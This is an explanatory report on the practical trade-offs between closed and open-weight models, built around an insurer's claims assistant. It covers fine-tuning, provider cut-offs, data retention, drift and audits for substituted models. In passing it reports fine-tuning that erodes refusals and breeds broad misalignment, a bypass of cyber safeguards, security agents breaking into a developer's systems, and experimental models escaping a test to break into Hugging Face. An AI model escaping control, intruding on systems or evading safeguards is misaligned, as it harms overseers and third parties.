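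### What fine-tuning gives, and what it can damage

The insurer could fine-tune an open-weight model on 5,000 old claims, each paired with the letter a handler approved. The training program shows the model a claim, compares its predictions with the approved letter word by word, and adjusts the weights to make that letter more likely. After many such steps, the model writes in the house style without pages of instructions. A small model may then do work that previously needed a large one. The insurer can also include examples that teach the model to discuss injuries it used to avoid. To save money, it would probably use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, one of the methods Anthropic named for its hidden safeguard, but here the insurer decides what the extra weights are for.

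Some closed developers sell fine-tuning too, but they keep the weights and the outer classifiers. Deployers also face limits on what they can collect from a closed model as training material. Provos advises deployers to save any visible reasoning, but Anthropic's API refuses requests that ask Claude to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer, and returns no recommended fallback model for them. An innocent "reasoning" field in a form that the model fills in can trigger the refusal. Deployers can still get a summary of the reasoning or ask for a short explanation.

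The main danger of fine-tuning is that it can undo earlier training. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is stored in the same weights that the insurer is adjusting, and the 5,000 helpful letters include no refusals to help preserve it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. The model's rate of harmful answers to a set of dangerous requests rose from under 1% to about 16%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo also became less safe when they fine-tuned it through the company's API, so the problem affects closed models too. Adding examples of proper refusals to the training data reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

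Later work makes the problem look harder to measure. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues (2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup caused surprising variation in safety scores. One reassuring test of a fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence that it is safe. The insurer would have to repeat the test, and do so again after each new round of training.

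Training on flawed data can also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws the user had not asked for. The model then gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a class. The study used harmful code, and it's unclear whether an insurer's old mistakes, such as wrongly rejected claims, would have a similar effect. The result is still a good reason to check the archive before training on it.

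The insurer's usual overnight test might miss all of this, because a fine-tuned model could do better on the 500 old claims while becoming more likely to help someone invent a burglary. The insurer needs a second test set, made up of requests the model should refuse, and it needs to keep the original weights so it can go back to them.

### The deployer's own mistakes

A drawback of taking control is that whoever sets the policy is also responsible for its mistakes. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch, and outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak. An insurer cannot match that effort. If it trains a model to drop its caution about medicine, and the model then writes a letter telling a claimant to stop taking a drug, the insurer can't blame a supplier's policy. It also has to rebuild,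 or do without, the filters that a closed service supplies.

This is a serious objection for a chatbot open to anyone on the internet, because some people will try to misuse it. It's weaker for an assistant that only claims handlers use and whose drafts they check. Anthropic's specialised classifiers look for content such as cyberattacks and dangerous biology. They don't check whether a letter cites the right clause or sum, so the insurer is responsible for those mistakes in every arrangement. In practice, the insurer is also responsible for false alarms, since the claimant waiting for a letter will complain to the insurer. How the law divides the blame is a separate question.

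A deployer also doesn't have to use every power it has. The insurer could host a model, pin the version and leave the weights unchanged, which would preserve whatever safety training the developer gave it. If handlers then complained about needless refusals, the insurer could try clearer instructions first and fine-tune only if those failed. Someone at the insurer would need the time and the test cases to judge properly which refusals were needless.

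## Dependence on a provider: lost access, retired models and data held by others

A deployer can choose versions and set refusal policies only while it has access to a model. How much it relies on a provider depends on who can end the service, how much notice the deployer gets, and what it has left afterwards. The contract covers only some of this. In June 2026, a government that was not a party to the contracts cut off every customer of Anthropic's newest model in a single evening.

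### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave a few cybersecurity partners the less restricted Mythos 5. On 12 June, it received an export-control directive from the US Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order required it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, later explaining that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

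That evening, Willison (2026) ran a script that sent the model a greeting through the API about once a minute. The script got a reply just before 9:58 p.m. A minute later, Fable 5 was unavailable, and the script got an error message with an instruction to use Opus 4.8. For an insurer in London, it was about 3 a.m. on Saturday. The cut-off came 4 hours and 38 minutes after the government's letter, and customers knew about the letter for only part of that time.

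Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in the letter that the government feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply. The method Amazon researchers had found for bypassing Fable 5's cyber safeguards had prompted the letter.

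Anthropic obeyed but disagreed. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws it had seen the model find this way were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. It argued that new releases would essentially stop across the industry if every developer had to recall a model over a finding like that. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

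The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. The law firm accepts that the fear of foreign military use had some factual basis, given the models' reported capabilities, but it found no precedent for a licence rule covering every foreign person in the world. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). One customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

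Access came back in stages. On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved American organisations, including their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the controls stayed in place for everyone else. Lutnick could change the list or bring back the licence requirement at any time, according to the news site The State of AI. On 30 June, after Anthropic had added its stricter cyber classifier, Lutnick announced that the 12 June controls "are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, and customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got it back a little later.

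Anthropic's account of the bypass looks fairly strong, since its later tests showed much weaker models doing the same things. But its customers still lost access to the model for almost three weeks, just as they would have lost it if the government had been right.

### Falling back to an older model

Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. An insurer whose assistant ran on Fable 5 could have changed the model's name in its software to Opus 4.8 and had drafts again within minutes. The drafts might not have been much worse on work that often triggered Fable 5's safeguards, though the drop in quality would probably have been larger on other work.

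The episode therefore gives Provos's argument only limited support. It confirms that a closed model can become unavailable even if the deployer's code hasn't changed. But a customer with a tested fallback would have lost very little production time, even without owning any weights. Fable 5 was also only three days old, so few careful companies would have moved live work to it. The same order a year later would have affected many more products, because companies would have built and tuned them around the model.

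Falling back to an older Claude model worked because the order named only two models. It would not help if Anthropic's whole API went down, if Anthropic closed the insurer's account, or if a government barred the insurer from using Anthropic. In those cases, the insurer would need a second provider or its own copy of a model.

Switching to another model can also take more than changing a name in the software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for affected customers, warned that a substitute might need its own review under internal policies, promises to customers, rules on data handling or industry regulations. It also advised companies to look for tools that called Fable 5 indirectly, for example through a setting that always picks the newest model, and to record which substitute they used and when. The insurer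 could do most of this in advance by running its 500 old claims through Opus 4.8 and having its compliance staff approve the results. Otherwise, it would have had to do that work in June while claimants waited.

Deployers who used Fable 5 only for testing had an easier time, as one would expect from Provos's division. They could postpone a red-teaming exercise until July or run it on an older model.

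### Retirement dates

Emergency orders are rare, but companies will probably retire every closed model they serve today eventually. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, according to *Model deprecations*, its public list of models and dates. After the retirement date, requests fail with the same type of error that Willison's script received in June.

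On 30 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it switched the model off on 30 November, about fourteen months after release. Opus 4.5 customers got 60 days' notice on 23 November and have until 22 January 2027 to switch. For newer models, Anthropic also gives an earliest possible retirement date, one year after launch. Fable 5 will stay available until at least 9 June 2027, unless a government intervenes.

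Sixty days is enough to change a model's name and rerun 500 claims, but it's tight if the new model words its letters differently and lawyers have to approve them again. The code may need changes too. To get steadier drafts, an insurer might well set a low temperature, the parameter that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Opus 5.5, the recommended replacement for Opus 4.5, returns an error if a request sets temperature to anything but its default.

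The notice may also fail to reach the people who need it. Anthropic emails customers who use the model on its own API, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages follow their own schedules, which can differ from Anthropic's, so an insurer that buys Claude through one of them has to watch the cloud company's list.

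Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and hopes to make old models available again. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process under these commitments, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The promise keeps models from being permanently lost, but it doesn't give customers a right to run them. If a claimant disputed a 2026 letter in 2029, the insurer could rerun the case on the original model only if Anthropic chose to offer it. An insurer that had saved the weights of an open model could rerun the case at any time, provided it had also kept software that could run the model.

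### Customers who lose access while others keep it

Sometimes a provider cuts off certain customers while still selling the model to others. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions such as China, wherever those companies operated. Under a rule like this, an insurer could lose its assistant if its shareholders sold a majority stake to a firm from an unsupported region.

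Competition between AI companies can have the same effect. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct Claude access of Windsurf, a start-up that sold a coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy it. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had less than five days' notice. AI developers are unlikely to see an insurer as a rival, but the insurer may well buy its drafting software from a start-up that competes with one of them. If that developer cut off the start-up, the insurer would lose the service and have no contract with the developer to rely on.

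The longest-running case of 2026 began with a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but it prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and on 26 February 2026 Anthropic refused. The next day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and gave them six months to phase it out, according to Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said that military contractors could not do any business with it. He called the decision "final", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

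Contractors waited seven months to learn what they had to do. The formal designation, on 3 March, rested on two procurement laws, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, according to the account of the court's opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation. TechSpot reports that she found no evidence of a real security threat and concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public objections. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The surviving designation applies to the military's own use of Claude and to contractors' use of it in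 Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), which is much narrower than the ban Hegseth first announced.

A contractor in March therefore had six months' notice, but couldn't tell whether to remove Claude from one project or from the whole company. Switching to an older Claude model wouldn't have helped, because the designation named the developer. A contractor already running another developer's open-weight model had nothing to remove, but an order against that developer would have obliged the contractor to stop using its copy too.

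Changes in price or quota are milder, and often push a customer towards a cheaper model. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, Anthropic's subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, after which they would have to buy credits. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic extended this access to 12 July after complaints. The limits applied only to subscriptions, so an assistant calling the API would not have been affected. If the insurer's programmers used Claude through a subscription, they had less than a fortnight to decide whether the model was worth paying extra for.

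### What the provider keeps

A provider can also keep a deployer's data after the deployer has left. Before Fable 5, many business customers had zero data retention, meaning the provider didn't store requests and answers after processing them. Anthropic withdrew this option for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and now keeps requests and answers for at least 30 days. It then deletes them unless it needs them for a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them longer.

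If the insurer sends the model 400 claims a day, Anthropic will be storing about $400 \times 30 = 12{,}000$ of them at any time, some with medical reports attached. Buying through a cloud company doesn't avoid this. According to AWS documentation, a customer must agree to share data with the model's developer before using Fable 5 on Amazon's cloud, and the model is otherwise listed as unavailable.

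Anthropic's reason is that serious attackers split their work across many sessions and accounts. A request that looks harmless may make sense only beside another made days later from a different account, so a system that deletes each conversation right after checking it will miss the pattern. Some of the misuse also comes from thieves using stolen business credentials, so the monitoring partly protects customers. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. It also admitted in June that the policy had hurt it with customers.

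In early September Anthropic offered a compromise, as Kovacs (2026) reported on the 2nd in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, a business can keep the stored conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan the conversations for signs of misuse and send any warnings to the customer's staff for review. Anthropic planned to make this broadly available later in the autumn and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until then. Other customers' conversations with these models are still kept for 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*.

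The compromise deals with storage, which was the main obstacle for many regulated companies. The insurer still has to send its claims data to servers it doesn't control for the model to read, and Anthropic's software still analyses the data afterwards. An insurer that finds either unacceptable has to host a model itself.

### The October intrusion at Anthropic

Stored data can also leak. On 26 October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up, disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. The agents got in through other companies' software for sales, human resources and IT, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Cathedral says they reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages, including some about Anthropic's advanced models.

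Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of systems, but said that customers' conversations, Claude's answers, source code and model weights were never exposed. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, it had cut off access the same day, and it had no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into the company's own software. Anthropic accused the start-up of overstating the national security implications and of not disclosing all its tests. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with good practice in security research.

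The two accounts differ mainly on how serious this was and how Cathedral behaved. They are compatible on what the agents reached, which matters most to the insurer, and Cathedral's list contains no customer conversations. Монахова reports in *ИИ-агенты стороннего стартапа взломали Anthropic* that the agents did reach personal data of both employees and customers. The insurer might therefore have had to worry about its account manager's contact details, but not about 12,000 claims.

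This is only modest evidence for self-hosting. The agents used the kind of business software that almost every company runs, and an insurer probably protects its own software less well than Anthropic does. Keeping the model in-house removes one place claims could leak from, but they are still in the insurer's claims system. However, a large provider is a more attractive target, and a break-in there could expose many customers at once. Retention also matters, because a thief can't steal conversations the provider has already deleted.

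### The dependence that remains with open weights

In the World Economic Forum article *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan compares using a closed model to renting and using an open one to owning. Kostanyan works for Reflection, an AI company that signed the July open letter in favour of open weights. He argues that when most businesses build on a few closed developers, an outage, price change or government action at any of them affects everyone downstream.

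The comparison works well for a model the insurer already runs on its own machines. No provider could have switched it off in June, it has no retirement date, and the claims stay in the building. But the insurer owns only one copy of one model. It still relies on others to supply the machines, license the model and release newer models.

An insurer that uses a hosted endpoint doesn't have its own copy of the model. Mayer Brown warns that the reasoning behind the June order could extend to any company that offers AI products over the cloud, particularly for cybersecurity. A host could therefore receive a letter like the one Anthropic received. The insurer could move to another host, but if the order covered the model itself, every host in the same country might have to drop it the same evening.

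Running the model in-house requires hardware, and few insurers own machines that can hold the largest open-weight models. Many would rent them, perhaps from the same cloud companies that resell closed models, and those companies can raise their prices or end the contract. Buying the hardware gives more protection, because chips the insurer already owns keep working even if their maker stops selling to it. The insurer still depends on the maker when it needs more chips or has to replace broken ones.

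The licence for a downloaded model may be generous, but the next version can have a stricter one, just as Alibaba's largest Qwen model has stricter terms than the smaller one. A developer can also stop publishing weights. The World Economic Forum article notes that the leading open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so the supply of new models depends on a fairly small group of companies in one country, and on whether governments elsewhere continue to allow the use of these models.

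Losing future releases harms a company much more slowly than losing access to a closed model, and how much it harms depends on the task. An insurer that drafts letters about burst pipes needs roughly the same skill from a model in 2029 as in 2026, and its software can add new policy wordings to each request, so a frozen model might serve it for years. A company that uses AI to find security flaws is worse off, because attackers will have newer models and its frozen one would fall further behind them every month.

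A copy of the weights is useful only if the deployer made it before needing it. In July, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the site from which many people download open weights. An insurer that planned to download its open-weight fallback model only in an emergency would have been depending on that site.

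## Reliability: stable behaviour, faithful serving and uptime

A model can be unreliable in three ways: its behaviour may change, the endpoint may serve something other than the model it names, or the service may not respond. Provos is mostly concerned with changing behaviour, which self-hosting should prevent because the weights stay the same. But answers also depend on the software around the weights, which caused the best-documented failures of 2025 and 2026. An insurer that self-hosts would have to run that kind of software itself.

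### Drift between versions

The best-known study of drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared how the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 answered the same questions. Accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 98% to 2%, and the share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

Part of this came from the design of the tests. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the original test was prime, so a model that always answered yes would score 100% and one that always answered no would score zero, even though neither could recognise a prime. In a revised test that included composite numbers, accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. The programming result mostly reflected a change in formatting. The June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting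 marks, and the test tried to run these along with the code, which caused an error. The test didn't check whether the code inside was correct.

The criticism weakens the claim that GPT-4 had become less capable, but a change in answer format can still cause errors in a deployer's software. If the insurer's system is built to read a number alone and the model starts adding a currency sign and a polite sentence, the letter may be wrong even though the model can still subtract the excess.

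### What a dated snapshot fixes

Both versions in that study were dated snapshots, which the developer keeps available under fixed names. A deployer that requested the March snapshot by name kept it until OpenAI retired it. One that requested "gpt-4" got the June version when OpenAI redirected that name. Using a snapshot therefore prevents the largest changes, and there is little reason to run a claims assistant without one.

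A provider can change the servers, the program that picks each word, the safety classifiers and any instructions it adds without changing the snapshot. The biology classifier retrained in August 2026, for example, changed which model answered some Fable 5 customers, even though they were still requesting the same model.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in its serving systems that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One initially sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this fault far more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go back to the same wrong server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters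 into English answers. The third, in the compiler for Google's AI chips, could make the system discard the most probable next word.

The effects also depended on where customers bought the model. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load, as many users had suspected. Outsiders cannot check this directly, but the denial is plausible because Anthropic traced each fault to a particular change in its post-mortem, and deliberate cost-cutting would be unlikely to put stray Thai characters in responses.

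A second set of failures came from the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026, when users of its coding assistant complained of worse answers. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, because long waits made the program appear frozen. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so the assistant continued without a record of why it was doing things. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more detail. One evaluation later showed that this instruction caused a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April.

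By then some customers had cancelled, and Fortune (2026) reports that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's API was unaffected. An insurer that called a Claude model directly, with its own instructions and effort setting, would have seen no change. If it had built its assistant on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a ready-made kit for such software, it could have had the same trouble as the programmers. Deployers can avoid much of this drift by taking only the model from the provider and writing the rest themselves.

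Self-hosting also lets the insurer decide when to update the serving software. Reider, Döring and colleagues (2026), in *From Manufacturing Event Logs to Simulation*, give this control as a reason for running the open-weight Qwen 3.6 on their own hardware. They controlled the weights, software versions and machines, so no provider could change any of these unnoticed. An insurer that self-hosts can still introduce its own bugs, but it knows when it made each update and can restore the previous version.

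### How many cases it takes to notice

Anthropic's evaluations missed the 2025 faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company also admitted relying too much on noisy evaluations, in which chance variation hides small changes. The insurer's overnight run is noisy in the same way.

Suppose the assistant normally cites the correct clause in 90% of claims, and the insurer wants to know whether accuracy has fallen to 87%. A common approximation for the number of test cases needed for each version is

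$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the usual accuracy and $d$ is the fall to be detected. Here it gives $16 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 / 0.03^2 = 1{,}600$ cases per version. The factor of 16 gives the insurer about an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. Since $d$ is squared, halving the fall to be detected quadruples the number of cases. With 500 claims per version, the insurer can reliably detect only a fall of about five points.

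The formula assumes that the two versions answer different claims. The insurer reruns the same ones, which makes the comparison less noisy because only claims whose result changed affect it. If 5% went from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, the insurer would need roughly $8 \times 0.07 / 0.03^2 \approx 620$ claims, not many more than it has. But a nightly test with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise a false alarm about every 20 nights, so it makes sense to rerun the test after a bad night. If a judge model grades the answers, the insurer also has to rule out drift in the judge.

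No test of this size would have caught the misrouting in its early weeks. Even if every affected answer had been wrong, a fault in 0.8% of requests would have lowered accuracy by only about 0.7 points, and detecting that would take nearly 28,000 cases per version. For rare faults, the insurer has to rely on handlers reporting odd drafts. Anthropic's 2025 investigation also began with user reports.

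### Different answers from identical weights

The same claim can produce different letters on two nights even when nobody has changed anything. This is normally deliberate, because the temperature setting allows some randomness. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable next word, so it should write the same letter every time.

Models often change their answers to a repeated question, even at temperature zero. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 economics problems, each in four versions, and asked each version five times at temperature zero. On average, the final answer changed 0.6 to 0.7 times over the five attempts. Some of this variation may come from differences between hosts, since Akimitsu used OpenRouter, an intermediary that can send repeated requests to different hosts.

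The rest of the explanation is rounding, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the other 4 in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

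A server changes the order in which it adds numbers depending on how busy it is. To save time, it processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and each request involves many long sums. In a large batch, each core of the chip can compute whole sums, but in a small one the software may split each sum among several cores to keep them all busy, then combine the parts. The number of other customers therefore affects the last digits of the insurer's calculation. This usually makes no difference to the letter, but when two words are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model produces, and the rest of the letter then follows from that word.

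Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times on a large open-weight Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

The lab fixed this by rewriting the routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers then matched, but the new routines were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the new routines, and 42 after the lab had improved one of them.

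LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers then added the method to SGLang, a free program for serving models. Their version was about 34% slower than normal on average, and they recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results. At first it supported only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. That excluded most of the largest open-weight models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

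This gives self-hosting a limited advantage. The insurer could run its overnight tests in the deterministic mode, so that a changed letter always has a cause it can look for. Closed services normally don't offer customers this mode. Reproducing a disputed letter is harder. The insurer would need the same weights, chips and software versions, and the mode would have to have been on when the assistant first wrote the letter, so keeping a copy is much easier.

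A model can be repeatable and still be wrong. Akimitsu found that models without a reasoning mode tended to give the same wrong answer each time, while reasoning models gave varying answers. This variation can be useful to an insurer, because a handler should look carefully at any claim for which the model produces two different sums.

### One model on many hosts

Hosts of an open-weight model all start from the same published weights, but their services can differ by much more than rounding error. One cause is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits, for example in half a byte instead of two bytes, so that the model needs less memory and is cheaper to run. Good quantisation often reduces accuracy only slightly, and some developers publish compressed weights themselves. Cruder methods can reduce accuracy more, especially on long chains of reasoning, where one early error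 can spoil every later step.

A host can also get the chat template wrong. A language model receives a conversation as a single stream of text, in which special markers show where the instructions end, where the user's message begins and where the model should start its reply. The developer trains the model with one arrangement of these markers. If the host leaves out a marker or drops the model's earlier reasoning, the model still answers, but from text in a format it wasn't trained on.

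Tool calls add another step that can fail. The insurer's assistant has to look up a policyholder's excess in the claims system. To do this, the model writes a function name and the policy number in a set format, and the host's software has to recognise that text and turn it into a structured request. If the software fails to do so, the claims system receives nothing, and the raw request may end up in the draft letter. The insurer might conclude that the model is bad at using tools when the fault is in a few lines of the host's code.

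Moonshot AI began to measure how faithfully other companies serve its Kimi K2 model in September 2025, after complaints about their versions. Its vendor verifier sends the same large set of requests to each host, compares how often the model calls a tool there and on Moonshot's own service, and counts how many calls have arguments in the required form. The early results differed widely between hosts. Moonshot has an interest in making its own service look good, but it published the verifier, so a deployer can repeat the test.

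Artificial Analysis had found similar differences a month earlier with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. It ran a set of 30 competition mathematics problems 32 times on each host. The median score was 93.3% on the best hosts, 80% on Microsoft's and 36.7% on the worst, which was run by a company that specialises in compressed models. Microsoft's servers had been using an old version of the serving software that did not apply the customer's setting for reasoning effort. These hosts will have changed since then, but the gap between them was larger than the gap between many rival models. A benchmark score for an open-weight model is therefore weak evidence of how a particular endpoint will perform.

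Some differences between endpoints are deliberate. *API-TAIL*, an October 2026 paper by TokenRhythm Technologies, examined endpoints for two mid-sized open-weight models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family. Of the 36 endpoints it classified, ten used four-bit weights, ignored the requested temperature or documented that they add their own instructions. The researchers had also found that one model developer's own endpoint applied a strong presence penalty, a setting that discourages the model from reusing words. This may make a chat livelier, but it is a poor fit for an insurer's letter, which should use the same term for the same thing throughout.

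### Testing for a substituted model

A host could also save money by quietly using a cheaper model for some requests. Comparing the text of the answers detects this much more efficiently than an ordinary accuracy test. If the substitute is ten percentage points less accurate and answers a tenth of the requests, overall accuracy falls by one point, and by the formula above an accuracy test would need 14,400 cases per version to detect the drop.

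Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed such a test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The auditor collects several answers to each prompt from the endpoint, and several more from a copy of the model that it runs itself. The test then compares how much the answers resemble each other within each group and between the groups:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the auditor's copy, $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the endpoint, and $E$ means the average. The function $k$ measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions where their text matches. If both sources give the same mix of answers, an answer is as similar to those from the other source as to those from its own, so the result is zero.

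For example, a prompt might allow only two answers, "covered" and "excluded". If the auditor's copy answers "covered" 90% of the time and the endpoint does so 70% of the time, two answers from the copy agree with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, and two from the endpoint with probability 0.58. An answer from the copy and one from the endpoint agree with probability $0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.66$. The result is $0.82 + 0.58 - 2 \times 0.66 = 0.08$. Samples vary by chance, so the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times to see how often a value this large appears when the source makes no difference.

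In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave a different mix of answers from the published weights. Quantisation or an extra instruction can have this effect, so the hosts weren't necessarily cheating, and later researchers have concentrated on distinguishing these causes from the use of a different model. *AgentProv* (2026) argues that hosts' own instructions cause text-based tests to wrongly flag honest providers. Its method instead compares which tools a model calls in prepared situations, and it told the two models apart in all 630 pairs evaluated.

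*API-TAIL* keeps to text but looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The auditor runs its own copy of the model over each answer and calculates

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

For each token $t$, $s_t$ is the surprisal, which is high when the model gave that token a low probability. $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprisal over all the tokens the model could have produced at that point. An answer from the advertised model should score near zero, and would exceed 3 only about once in 740 times under ideal conditions. If an honest host uses unusual settings, the scores of all its answers shift together, so the auditor first adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the scores centre on zero. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and compares that count with what the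 real model produces under a range of legitimate settings.

In 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and settings, 200 requests gave *API-TAIL* at least a 69% chance of detecting a host that replaced a tenth of its answers. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. Adapted versions of the 2024 test and of the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) never detected this level of substitution once the researchers set them to tolerate the same range of honest settings. But *API-TAIL* failed completely in one of the 16 cases, in which the substitute was the model's previous release, running on the developer's own platform with its default settings. Customers are unlikely to notice this substitution, which makes it one of the more tempting ones.

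An audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor, so an insurer could afford one every week. The insurer would need a copy of the weights, so it couldn't audit a closed model this way. It could still compare a closed model's answers with saved answers from the previous month to see whether the service had changed, but this wouldn't show which model was running. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) tries to identify hosted models from the summaries of their reasoning, and warns that methods based only on output or style are often easy to defeat.

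For the insurer, a host's honesty matters less than the quality of the letters it produces. A host that serves the advertised model with a broken template can produce worse letters than one that secretly substitutes another good model. The insurer would do best to run its 500 claims on each host it is considering before choosing one, then use the substitution tests to check that the service has not changed.

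### Published uptime

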